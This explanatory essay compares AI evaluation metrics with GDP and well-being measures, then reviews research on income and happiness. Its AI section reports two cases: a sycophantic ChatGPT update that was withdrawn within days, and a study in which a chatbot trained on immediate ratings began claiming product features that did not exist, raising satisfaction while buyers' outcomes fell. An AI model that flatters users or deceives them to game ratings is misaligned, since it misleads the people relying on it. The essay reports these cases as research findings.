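# When aggregate scores for AI models diverge from what users experience

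## How an average score can part from what users experience

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, the programs behind products such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, judge them mostly by averages. Millions of people bring very different requests to such a product, and nobody can read more than a small fraction of the replies, so developers summarize a model's performance in a few numbers. These include the share of test questions it answers correctly, the share of users who prefer it to a rival, and the share of its replies that break no safety rule. Any of these numbers can improve while some users end up worse off.

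### The numbers and who relies on them

An aggregate metric is one number, usually an average or a share, that summarises many users, conversations or test items. An institution's headline indicator is the aggregate metric it mainly uses to make and defend its decisions. The best-known example is gross domestic product (GDP).

The most familiar aggregate metric in AI is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that developers use to score and compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and divided each into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match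 the correct one.

Other numbers come from users. A pairwise preference is a judgment that one of two model answers is better. The website Arena, formerly LMArena, collects these judgments by showing visitors two models' answers side by side. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site pools the votes into chess-style ratings and publishes a ranking. Developers also use preferences to build a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. A thumbs rating is a user's optional approval or disapproval of an answer or conversation. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of users on the old one.

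A safety score is usually the share of replies that comply with the developer's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports a "safe completion rate" on deliberately hard cases that resemble real conversations, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI gives separate scores for users under 18, who are a subgroup, meaning a part of the user population with a shared trait such as age, language, disability or vulnerability. Reporting a metric separately for each subgroup is called disaggregation. However, the under-18 scores come from their own test cases under stricter rules, so they can't be compared directly with the general scores.

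In simulated mental-health conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI measured the share of assistant messages that violated no policy. A disastrous message lowers this score as much as a mildly improper one.

Fixed benchmarks are used in decisions about releases, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one release decision in detail. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the cost of accuracy or their interests. Before updating ChatGPT, the company would run benchmarks, which it treated as a proxy for usefulness, along with safety evaluations and hands-on trials by experts. It would then run a small A/B test, and staff would look at thumbs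 ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025, some of the experts felt that an update was slightly off, but the evaluations and the A/B test looked good, and OpenAI launched it. The company withdrew the update within days.

An experiential measure uses people's reports of their own experience, gathered through surveys, ratings, diaries or interviews. An outcome measure records what happened to them, regardless of how they felt about it, such as whether they reached a correct decision or how long a job took. A thumbs-up rate is an experiential measure, but it is also an aggregate metric, so it can hide an unhappy minority just as a benchmark average can. Most benchmark scores are neither experiential nor outcome measures, because no user takes part in the test. Weidinger and colleagues cite a survey of the field in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up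 to December 2023 took account of people interacting with the system.

### Four gaps

An average score can hide poor results for some users, because gains for many can offset losses for a few. Suppose one model answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions correctly, and another does the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both score 70%, but a user with a medical question would be much better served by the second. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) calls this difference between two models a "profile gap", measured as the average size of the difference in their accuracy across categories (40 percentage points here), and finds pairs of real models with similar totals but distinct profiles. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how faithfully a benchmark's total score represents performance across the subjects the benchmark is meant to cover.

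People can like something now and regret it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with 200 people in a simulated online shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask a chatbot about products whose features the shop did not display. The researchers had trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after a simulated purchase had played out. A language model played the customers during training in both cases. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

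On a five-point scale, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged 3.74 at first and 2.65 in hindsight, while the other chatbot averaged 3.69 and then 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers said they would keep or return the item, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Anyone choosing between the two on immediate ratings would therefore have picked the worse one, because its initial score was slightly higher. The purchases were pretend, the model was small and its replies were prewritten, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants.

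A benchmark score can rise without a matching improvement in the ability it is meant to measure, just as pupils who drill old exam papers may get better mainly at exam papers. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles in their review offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their examples is a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Even so, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly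 report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

Optimisation can widen this gap. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Liang and colleagues observed this in their simulations. They scored each customer's real result at −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price. As training on immediate feedback continued, the chatbot began to claim features that the products lacked. Satisfaction rose steadily, while the real result fell below zero.

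*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) presents mathematical results in which whether this decline occurs depends on how the error, meaning the gap between proxy and goal, behaves at the extremes. If extremely good results are more common than extreme errors, choosing the highest scorer remains a sensible way to find a good model. As extreme errors become more common, the top scores increasingly reflect error, and pushing the score higher first stops helping and eventually does harm.

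People can give good ratings to answers that served them badly, just as a patient may praise a kind doctor who missed the diagnosis. Jung and colleagues studied Arena votes on mathematical problems with a definite answer. They had two language models grade the replies and kept the 2,143 cases where the grades agreed. When one reply was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. Voters made mistakes on complex formulas and on precise calculations such as discounts, taxes and square roots. They may never come to regret these mistakes, since a user who has accepted a wrong tax calculation has no particular reason to go back to it.

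### A thousand users

A good average can hide large harms to a minority of users. In an invented example, an old model gives each of 1,000 users a benefit of 0.5, on a scale where zero means no difference and negative numbers mean harm. A new model gives 950 of them a benefit of 2 and the other 50 a benefit of −20.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean benefit | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Median benefit | 0.5 | 2 |
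| Share of users who prefer it | 5% | 95% |
| Mean benefit of the 50 harmed users | 0.5 | −20 |

The new model does better in the first three rows. Its mean is higher because 950 people gain 1.5 each, a total of 1,425, while 50 people lose 20.5 each, a total of 1,025. The mean would drop below its old level only if each of the 50 lost more than 28.5. The median (the benefit of the user in the middle) and the win rate (the share who prefer the new model) are even less sensitive to these losses. Neither would change if the 50 lost 2,000 each, because the median depends only on the middle of the distribution and the win rate ignores the size of gains and losses.

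The mean is calculated correctly, and total benefit did rise. A person who cares only about the total would release the new model, while a person who puts avoiding severe harm first would hold it back. They could not have this disagreement from the first three rows alone, because those rows don't show that 5% of users are at −20.

The example also assumes that we can see what each user gets from both models. In an ordinary A/B test, each person receives only one version, so nobody observes what the other would have done for them. Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?* that if half of the users given each version click, the change may have affected no one, or it may have led half of users to start clicking and the other half to stop. The data are consistent with both possibilities and everything in between, however many people take part.

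Kallus's formulas give upper and lower limits on the share of users harmed. If 80% of users are satisfied with the old version and 85% with the new, the share who went from satisfied to dissatisfied could be anything from zero to 15%. In the invented case, this share can be calculated exactly only because the old model gave everyone the same benefit. Kallus also considers the average effect on the worst-affected users. For the worst-affected 5% in the invented case, that average is −20.5. Real data generally provide only upper and lower limits for this figure too.

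Disaggregation can narrow the range. Suppose blind users make up a tenth of the users in the satisfaction example, and their satisfaction fell from 80% to 50% while the overall figure rose. The minimum share of all users who switched from satisfied to dissatisfied is then 3% instead of zero. But somebody has to think of looking at that subgroup and recognise the harm. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, used 175 prompts on three models and found nearly three times the rate of harm on prompts about vision as on prompts about neurodivergence and learning disabilities. The ratio is rough because the study used so few prompts and only four annotators. The more useful finding may be the kinds of harm, which include pity and the reinforcement of harmful behaviour. General-purpose evaluations tend to miss these, but people with lived experience of disability can spot them.

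### When two measures disagree

If a benchmark score goes up and a survey of users gets worse, the benchmark may be flawed, but the survey may also be misleading. The people who answered may be unusually annoyed, or they may misjudge what the product did for them. If a developer trains a chatbot to flatter less, for example, approval could well fall as the advice improves. Both results can also be accurate because they measure different things, as the mean and the complaints of the 50 harmed users would in the invented case.

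Weidinger and colleagues compare the situation to the early history of thermometers. Early instruments gave different readings, so their makers looked for a reliable liquid, and calibrating the instruments changed how scientists understood temperature. Weidinger and colleagues recommend checking several imperfect methods against one another.

Liang and colleagues could check users' ratings against real results because they had the full table of product features. On the real-result scale, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16 and the other 0.43, which is consistent with the hindsight ratings. For the first chatbot, immediate ratings showed no significant correlation with real results. Most chatbot conversations have no such table to check against. If somebody asks whether to leave a job, a researcher could collect a rating that day, another a year later, and the person's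 income in between, and might find that the three conflict.

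## National output and reported well-being

GDP is the market value of everything a country produces over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments use it to spot recessions and compare countries, and over several decades it also became the usual measure of how well a country is doing. The economist Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress against this use in 1934. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* quotes his warning that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income".

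### What GDP counts and omits

GDP adds up very different things by weighting them by price. Unpaid work, such as caring for a relative at home, has no price, so it isn't counted, and neither are leisure and friendship. A dollar spent by a billionaire adds as much as a dollar spent by a poor family, even if it does far less good. In an article for the International Monetary Fund, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues point out that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rose slightly from $58,333 in late 2019 to $58,454 in mid-2021, a period in which Covid killed large numbers of people and millions lost their jobs.

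GDP includes spending on repair work. The economist Joseph Stiglitz points out in Scientific American's *GDP Is the Wrong Tool for Measuring What Matters* that treating people harmed by opioids and rebuilding after a hurricane both raise GDP. It also makes no deduction for the natural resources a country uses up.

In 2008 French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked Stiglitz to chair a commission on better measures, with Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. Its 2009 report recommended looking at the income and consumption of households instead of production. According to the OECD, the report also recommended considering income and consumption together with wealth, and publishing figures on distribution alongside every average.

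The commission favoured median household income as a guide to the typical household. Suppose five households earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. Both the mean and the median are $40,000. If the richest household's income rises to $160,000, the mean rises to $60,000 but the median stays at $40,000. Stiglitz writes that US median income has barely changed for decades while GDP has grown. Distribution is only one reason GDP and median income can diverge, so adjusting GDP for inequality does not make it a measure of the median household's income.

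The commission also wanted statistical offices to ask people for a life evaluation, meaning an overall judgment of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Two years later, events in North Africa brought that recommendation much publicity.

### Egypt and Tunisia before the uprisings

Mass protests toppled Tunisia's government in January 2011 and ended Hosni Mubarak's rule in Egypt in February. For several years, the polling company Gallup had been asking adults in both countries to place their lives, now and five years ahead, on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Gallup's *Egypt* explains that people count as "thriving" if they give their present life at least 7 and their future life at least 8. The share thriving can therefore fall because life has got worse or because people expect less of the future.

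The table combines figures from HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose* and USSEE's *Growth of GDP and Discontent in Egypt and Tunisia*. Its share for Egypt in 2010 is the corrected one from Gallup's original article, Clifton and Morales's *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains*.

| Year | Egypt, GDP per head | Egypt, thriving | Tunisia, GDP per head | Tunisia, thriving |
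|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $4,762 | 29% | $7,182 | – |
| 2007 | – | 25% | – | – |
| 2008 | – | 13% | $8,891 | 24% |
| 2010 | $6,367 | 12% | $9,489 | 14% |

Egypt's output per head rose by about a third in five years, while the share of people thriving fell by more than half. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people each year before 2009 and about 2,000 each year afterwards, so the drop is too large to be sampling error.

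The cut-off could have exaggerated the fall, since a person who slips from 7 to 6 no longer counts as thriving, while someone who slips from 10 to 7 still may. But Egypt's mean life evaluation also fell, from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010, according to *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, 2018). HuffPost also cites a separate pollster, Pew, which found that the share of Egyptians calling the economy good fell from 53% to 20% over the same three years.

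Better figures on distribution, which the commission had asked for, might also have missed much of the discontent. Gallup found that only the richest fifth of Egyptians rated their lives better in 2010 than in 2009, which fits the explanation that the rich took the gains. But Clifton and Morales report that life ratings had fallen since 2005 in every income group in Egypt, including the richest, and that they fell at similar rates across all groups in Tunisia. Arampatzi and colleagues add that measured income inequality did not worsen in most economies of the region, and that spending by the poorest 40% grew faster than average in many of them.

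Arampatzi and colleagues tested four other explanations across the Middle East and North Africa: autocracy, living standards, jobs and corruption. They separated the decline in life evaluation caused by more people being dissatisfied from the decline caused by dissatisfaction lowering people's ratings more. Suppose people who are unhappy with their living standard rate their lives one point lower than everyone else. If their share of the population grows from 30% to 50%, the national average falls by 0.2. If their share stays at 30% but the gap doubles to two points, the average falls by 0.3. The spread of dissatisfaction with living standards contributed most to the decline, followed by worsening job prospects. Corruption, in the form of favours for relatives and friends of the powerful, came to have a larger effect on how people rated their lives. Protesters later named the same grievances.

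Rising expectations are harder to rule out. Young people were better educated than their parents and expected better jobs, so they may have become less happy without getting poorer. Arampatzi and colleagues did not test this separately, because disappointed expectations could contribute to any of the four grievances.

Egypt lost 12 of the 17 points between 2007 and 2008. Gallup's *Egypt* reports that satisfaction with public transport fell from 78% to 48%, but that happened between 2009 and 2010, so it can't explain the earlier drop. Rising world food prices fit the dates better, and Egypt imported much of its food. Satisfaction with personal freedom also fell, from 77% in 2005 to 47% in 2010, but those two figures can't show whether it fell between 2007 and 2008.

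None of this shows that low life evaluations caused the revolts, or that Gallup could have predicted them. In Tajikistan and Cambodia, Gallup found only 3% of people thriving in 2010, and neither government fell the following year. A steep decline may be a better warning than a low level, but researchers testing that would have to count the countries where ratings fell steeply and no revolt followed. Clifton and Morales published their article after the protests had begun, when they already knew which two countries to examine.

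### US consumer sentiment, 2022–2024

The University of Michigan asks a sample of Americans every month about their finances, the outlook for business and whether it is a good time to buy large household items. It combines the answers into an index of consumer sentiment. In June 2022 the index fell to 50, the lowest reading on record at the time. Consumer prices had risen by 9% in a year, so the low reading was not very surprising. By mid-2023 inflation was down to about 3%, and unemployment stayed below 4% all year, but the index still ended 2023 near 70, compared with about 100 just before the pandemic.

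Bolhuis, Cramer, Schulz and Summers (2024), in *The Cost of Money is Part of the Cost of Living*, argue that economists were looking at the wrong measure of prices. Since 1983 the main US consumer price index has measured the cost of owning a home by the rent it would fetch. The index excludes interest on mortgages and car loans. The monthly payment on a 30-year mortgage of $300,000 is about $1,265 at 3%, roughly the rate in 2021, and about $1,996 at 7%, roughly the rate in 2023. A new buyer would pay 58% more at the higher rate, and the index would not directly record any of that increase.

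The four economists predicted sentiment from unemployment and official inflation, based on the historical relationship between the three, and measured how far actual sentiment fell short. The shortfall was strongly correlated with borrowing costs. Alternative inflation measures that included those costs accounted for almost three-quarters of the shortfall in 2023.

This is good evidence that borrowing costs mattered, but exactly how much is less certain. Most American homeowners had fixed-rate mortgages, so their payments did not rise. An inflation measure that applies the latest mortgage rate to everyone overstates what the average household paid, though it does reflect the costs facing people who wanted to move. Higher prices also led to the rise in interest rates, and at the end of 2023 prices were nearly a fifth higher than before the pandemic. Some people were probably still angry about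 the cost of groceries, which had stopped rising quickly but had not fallen.

Party loyalty is a rival explanation. Cummings and Mahoney (2023), in *Asymmetric amplification and the consumer sentiment gap*, found that Republicans' sentiment responds more strongly than Democrats' to which party holds the presidency. This lowers the national average under a Democratic president even if the economy is unchanged. They attributed about 30% of the gap to this asymmetry, while Bolhuis and colleagues attributed three-quarters to borrowing costs. The two teams made their estimates separately, and the shares add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap or at least one is too high.

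The tone of the news may have contributed too. Harris and Sojourner (2024), in *Why are Americans so displeased with the economy?*, compared an index of the tone of economic news with the tone that economic conditions would predict. The news had been gloomier than predicted since 2018, and the difference widened from 2021. But journalists also report on what their readers worry about. If high mortgage rates upset both readers and reporters, the tone of the news would track sentiment without causing much of it.

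Evidence from other countries supports borrowing costs as an explanation for the gloom. Bolhuis and colleagues found that unexplained gloom in those countries was also correlated with rises in interest rates, a pattern that American party politics can't easily account for.

### Showing that an indicator left something out

To show that a survey picked up something real that an indicator left out, researchers have to name the missing thing and measure it independently of that survey. Borrowing costs meet this condition because banks publish their rates. Dissatisfaction with living standards in Egypt meets it less well because it is also a survey answer. A person in a bad mood may rate both their living standard and their life low in the same interview, and the two ratings would then be correlated even if nothing material had changed.

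A factor missing from the aggregate figures should also affect some people more than others, and their reports of well-being should differ accordingly. If mortgage rates explain American gloom, mood should have fallen more among renters who hope to buy than among owners who have paid off their homes. If the cause is more negative news coverage, there is little reason to expect that difference. Comparing renters and owners who support the same party would help, because the two groups may vote differently.

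The explanation should then hold in places or periods other than those that suggested it. Foreign evidence supports the interest-rate explanation to some extent. Even an explanation that passes all these tests may account for only part of a gap, and some of the rest may come from how people answer surveys.

### Dashboard, index or life evaluation

Economists who agree that GDP is not enough disagree about what to put beside it. Stiglitz's commission wanted a dashboard, a limited set of separate indicators. Stiglitz compares it to a car's dashboard, where the speedometer might read 70 miles an hour and the fuel gauge might show enough for 200 miles. Both numbers are useful to the driver, but their sum, 270, is meaningless. With separate indicators, a government can also see where the trouble is, and each country can choose the ones that matter most to it. Stiglitz suggests that advanced countries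 share five to ten, and considers the 232 indicators for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals far too many.

Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026) object in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* that a dashboard does not show whether things have improved overall when some indicators rise and others fall. Politicians can then quote whichever numbers suit them. Dashboards also mix the conditions for a good life, such as income, with its results, and rarely show how much each item matters.

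A composite index combines several measures into one score, so somebody has to choose the weights. The best-known example, the UN's Human Development Index, gives equal weight to percentage changes in its measures of longevity, education and income. Benjamin and colleagues call this arbitrary and propose taking the weights from the public. Survey respondents would rate many aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then choose between pairs of options in which one aspect is slightly better and another slightly worse. Their choices would show how much of one aspect they would give up for another, and this would set the weights. The ratings and weights correspond to the quantities and prices in GDP.

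In an early version of the index, which covered 136 aspects of well-being, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest weight. If that weight is set to 1, people's health has a weight of almost 0.75 and average income at most 0.54. With health at 0.75, a policy that raised health by five points and lowered freedom from corruption by four would score 3.75 minus 4, a small loss. This is the best case for an index, because it makes the trade-off explicit and leaves the judgment to the people affected. However, the choices are hypothetical, and a high enough score on health can still make up for a low one on freedom from corruption.

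Someone also has to decide how much inequality matters. Benjamin and colleagues point out that simple addition gives the same result for a society in which everyone is at 50 as for one in which half the people are at 10 and half are at 90. Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues illustrate the effect of this choice in an experimental comparison of the United States and the European Union. Average household income was higher in the United States throughout 2000–2022. After the researchers adjusted for length of life and for inequality in both lifespan and income, the EU was ahead from around 2010, even when they assumed only a moderate dislike of inequality. If they had assumed none, the United States would have kept much more of its lead.

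The economist Richard Layard would make happiness the goal of public policy. Burger and colleagues report the argument that people want income, health and even freedom because these make life better, but want a good life for its own sake. In a life evaluation, each respondent decides how much different things matter and may consider some that no expert thought to list. Statisticians can then work out which conditions go with high ratings and use the results to set priorities. The British Treasury already lets officials include life satisfaction in cost-benefit analysis.

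Benjamin and colleagues, however, cite research, some of it their own, in which answers about happiness or life satisfaction did not capture everything people cared about when they made choices. Life evaluations can also rise while a country ruins its environment or neglects a minority, and a policy may take years to affect them. For these reasons, Burger and colleagues want life evaluation to be the headline indicator in a dashboard that also includes measures of inequality and sustainability, rather than governments' only goal.

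All three approaches need the separate indicators in practice. An index is calculated from them, and a government that tracks life evaluation needs them to find out why it changed. The remaining dispute is whether to use a single headline number, which would settle trade-offs that a dashboard leaves open.

### The UN and European indicators in late 2026

In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts to recommend indicators that go beyond GDP. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, May 2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, close to half of which come from the Sustainable Development Goals. The dashboard includes life satisfaction and loneliness. For income, the group chose household disposable income per person, which is a mean, and listed inequality separately instead of using the median.

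The group did not agree on a headline indicator and offered two illustrations. One adjusts household income according to how a country's inequality compares with a fixed reference level. The other also reduces that figure for poor results in areas such as health or the environment. Researchers have estimates of how people value longer lives, but they have not yet worked out the weights for several other areas. Several of the proposed indicators also arrive two to four years late, whereas governments get GDP figures every quarter.

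Governments are divided over the headline number as well. A paper sent to member states in September 2026 drew on more than 160 submissions. Some contributors want no headline number, others want a few, and others want a single index (United Nations, 2026). On 10 November the UN announced that talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, with consultations first and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries have started before any agreement, and Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators.

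The European Commission already has both a dashboard and indices. According to Giovannini and colleagues, its staff and advisers narrowed more than 1,000 indicators to 140, then selected 50 for a shorter version. They also calculated an overall index and one for each of six components, including current well-being and inclusiveness. In 2025 the Commission called the dashboard "mature enough" to use in evaluating policy and deciding on investments and reforms. Over the past decade, the EU's well-being index has risen broadly in line with GDP per head, so the Commission has not yet faced a divergence like the one in Egypt.

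## Income and happiness: how far self-reports can be trusted

The proposals to put life evaluation beside GDP depend on people being able to report how well their lives are going. Researchers have debated this at length in studying whether people with more money are happier. The answer depends partly on what "happier" means. It can mean a high life evaluation or good experienced affect, which is a person's feelings from moment to moment, such as enjoyment, worry or boredom. A surgeon who is proud of a long career but tired and tense most days would score high on life evaluation and low on experienced affect.

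### The $75,000 plateau

Kahneman and Deaton (2010) compared life evaluation with affect in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, using more than 450,000 responses to a telephone survey for which Gallup interviewed about 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. The interviewers measured life evaluation with the same kind of 0-to-10 ladder as Gallup's surveys in Egypt and Tunisia. To measure affect, they asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt enjoyment, happiness, worry, sadness or stress "during a lot of the day yesterday", and whether they had smiled or laughed a lot. Kahneman and Deaton averaged the answers on enjoyment, happiness and smiling into a score for positive affect, and those on worry and sadness into a score for "blue affect".

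They plotted both against the logarithm of income, so doubling an income from $20,000 to $40,000 counts as much as doubling it from $80,000 to $160,000. This makes sense because an extra $100 means more to a person on the minimum wage than to an executive.

Life evaluation rose with income through the top group. Households on $90,000 to $120,000 a year averaged 0.23 points higher on the ladder than those on $60,000 to $90,000, and households above $120,000 averaged another 0.23 points higher. Between the lower two groups, positive affect rose by 0.8 of a percentage point and blue affect fell by 1.3. Between the upper two, neither changed by a statistically significant amount, although the comparison covered more than 110,000 people. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that feelings stopped improving somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000, and they gave the midpoint, $75,000, which people have quoted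 ever since.

They were comparing different people at one time, so the result does not mean that someone on $100,000 would be indifferent to a raise.

### Remembered and momentary feelings

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, objected that a question about yesterday measures memory. To answer, a person has to recall many moments and combine them into one judgment, and psychologists have found that people give some moments more weight than others. According to the peak-end rule, people remember an episode roughly as the average of its most intense moment and its last, and its length makes little difference.

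Suppose a patient rates the pain of a medical procedure every minute, giving 2, 5 and 8. The peak and the end are both 8, so the patient will remember the procedure as about an 8. If the doctor continues for two more minutes, which the patient rates 4 and 2, total pain rises from 15 to 21, but the average of the peak and the end falls to 5.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but stayed unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two-thirds chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more.

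Answers about yesterday may have the same weakness, since a pleasant evening could outweigh hours of boredom at work. Memory is still worth measuring because people act on it. A patient who remembers a check-up as agony may not come back for the next one. Later reports are also sometimes better. In the simulated online shop, buyers' hindsight ratings were more accurate because they had learned whether the product met their requirement, but someone recalling how yesterday felt has usually learned nothing new about it.

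Experience sampling largely avoids the problem. Killingsworth's volunteers entered their usual waking and sleeping times in a smartphone app and chose how many prompts they wanted each day (the default was three). The app divided their waking day into that many intervals and sent a prompt at a random moment in each one, so people could not choose to report only when they had something to complain about. They answered the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Killingsworth collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans of working age and averaged each person's answers.

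He found that average happiness rose with the logarithm of income at almost exactly the same rate above $80,000 as below it. The relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.17 for life satisfaction), but it continued well past $200,000.

Killingsworth suspected that the plateau came more from the yes-or-no questions than from memory. More than 80% of well-paid respondents gave the happiest possible answer, which left little room for higher scores. On his own scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the maximum. A thumbs rating has the same limitation, because thumbs-up is the highest rating a user can give, whether the answer was adequate or superb.

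Killingsworth's sample has its own weaknesses. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 33, and the main analysis left out people without jobs. The typical participant ignored more than a quarter of the prompts, and people may be less likely to answer when they are very busy or upset. But the incomes in the sample closely matched the census, and happiness kept rising with income when Killingsworth included everyone in the United States who had used the app.

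### Where the plateau was

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) reports that both earlier results were in the data. The three researchers had guessed that money stops helping an unhappy minority at some point, while everyone else keeps getting happier as their income rises.

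To check, they ranked the people within each income band by average happiness, so a person at the 15th percentile was happier than 15% of people with a similar income. They then measured how steeply happiness at each percentile rose with income below and above $100,000, roughly the old threshold adjusted for inflation.

| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
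| 5th (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15%, happiness rises quickly with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. By the 35th percentile of happiness, it rises at about the same rate above and below $100,000. At the 85th percentile, it rises faster above $100,000 than below. The researchers had not expected this last result, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the plateau among the least happy.

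Killingsworth had missed the plateau because the flattening among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest offset each other in the average. Kahneman and Deaton had found it because their questions could detect little except unhappiness. Killingsworth and colleagues compare those questions to a dementia test, which can show how severe someone's dementia is but can't rank healthy people by intelligence, because nearly all of them pass. If Kahneman and Deaton had called their measure "unhappiness", they would have had no reason to conclude that the plateau applied to the happy majority.

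Both of the original studies broke happiness down by income, but they used one average for each income band, which hid the unhappy minority within the bands. In Killingsworth's 2021 data, averages by income would also hide a difference between people who value money differently. The link between income and happiness was more than four times as steep among people who considered money relatively important as among those who considered it relatively unimportant.

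Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the unhappy people on high incomes may be suffering from things that money can't fix, such as bereavement or clinical depression, but they did not test this. The data at $50,000 and $200,000 also come from different people, so they don't show anyone getting richer and staying unhappy.

All of these effects are small. The median person in a household on $250,000 was about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in a household on $15,000. In the Gallup data, a headache made more than three times as much difference to people's feelings as a fourfold difference in income.

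### Counting unpleasant time

Experience sampling interrupts people for weeks, so Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) devised a less burdensome substitute, the Day Reconstruction Method. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or having lunch, and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they then record what they were doing and who was with them, and rate how strongly they felt each of several emotions, usually from 0 to 6. Going through the day in order helps people recall particular moments instead of giving a general impression. Researchers can also weight each episode by its length, which people tend not to do when they judge a day as a whole.

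Kahneman and Alan Krueger used these diaries to calculate the U-index, the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode counts as unpleasant if its strongest feeling is negative. Suppose a woman is awake for 16 hours. During a one-hour commute she rates frustration 4 and happiness 2, and during a one-hour argument she rates anger 5 and everything else lower. In every other episode a positive feeling is strongest. Two of her 16 hours are unpleasant, so her U-index is 12.5%.

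The index requires only that a respondent can tell which of her feelings was strongest. If she rates everything high, her ratings for frustration and happiness both rise and the result stays the same. However, the index ignores intensity, so an hour of mild irritation counts as much as an hour of despair. Its average can also hide the people who feel bad most of the time. A national figure of 12.5% could mean that everyone has two bad hours a day, or that one person in eight feels bad all day.

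The American Time Use Survey, a time diary, asks people how they felt during a few of the previous day's activities. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* describes research that used the survey and found no relationship between income and daily happiness, and other research that found the same in German data. A short diary from a single day might well miss an effect as small as Killingsworth's, but the smartphone volunteers may also have been unusual.

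### When the answers are only ranks

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, raise a more basic problem. If a survey offers the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", we know their order but not the distances between them. Researchers usually score them 1, 2 and 3 and average the scores, which assumes the distances are equal.

Suppose everyone in group A answers 2, while half of group B answers 1 and half answers 3. Which group comes out happier on average depends on the values assigned to the three answers.

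| Scores for the three answers | Average of group A | Average of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 5 | 3.5 |

All three scorings keep the answers in the right order, but which group has the higher average depends on how the answers are spaced. Everyone in group A gives at least the middle answer, compared with only half of group B, but a larger share of group B gives the top answer. If one group had the larger share at or above every possible cut-off, no respacing of the answers could give it the lower average.

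Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings from happiness research and showed that none holds without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed. According to their companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, the findings include the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, and the claim that people are least happy in middle age.

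The plateau is less vulnerable than most findings to this objection. If richer and poorer people at the 15th percentile have the same average score, any relabelling that keeps those scores in order will leave them equal. The acceleration at the top is more vulnerable, because if a step near the top of the scale stands for a smaller change in feeling than a step in the middle, the true increase could be steady or even slowing down.

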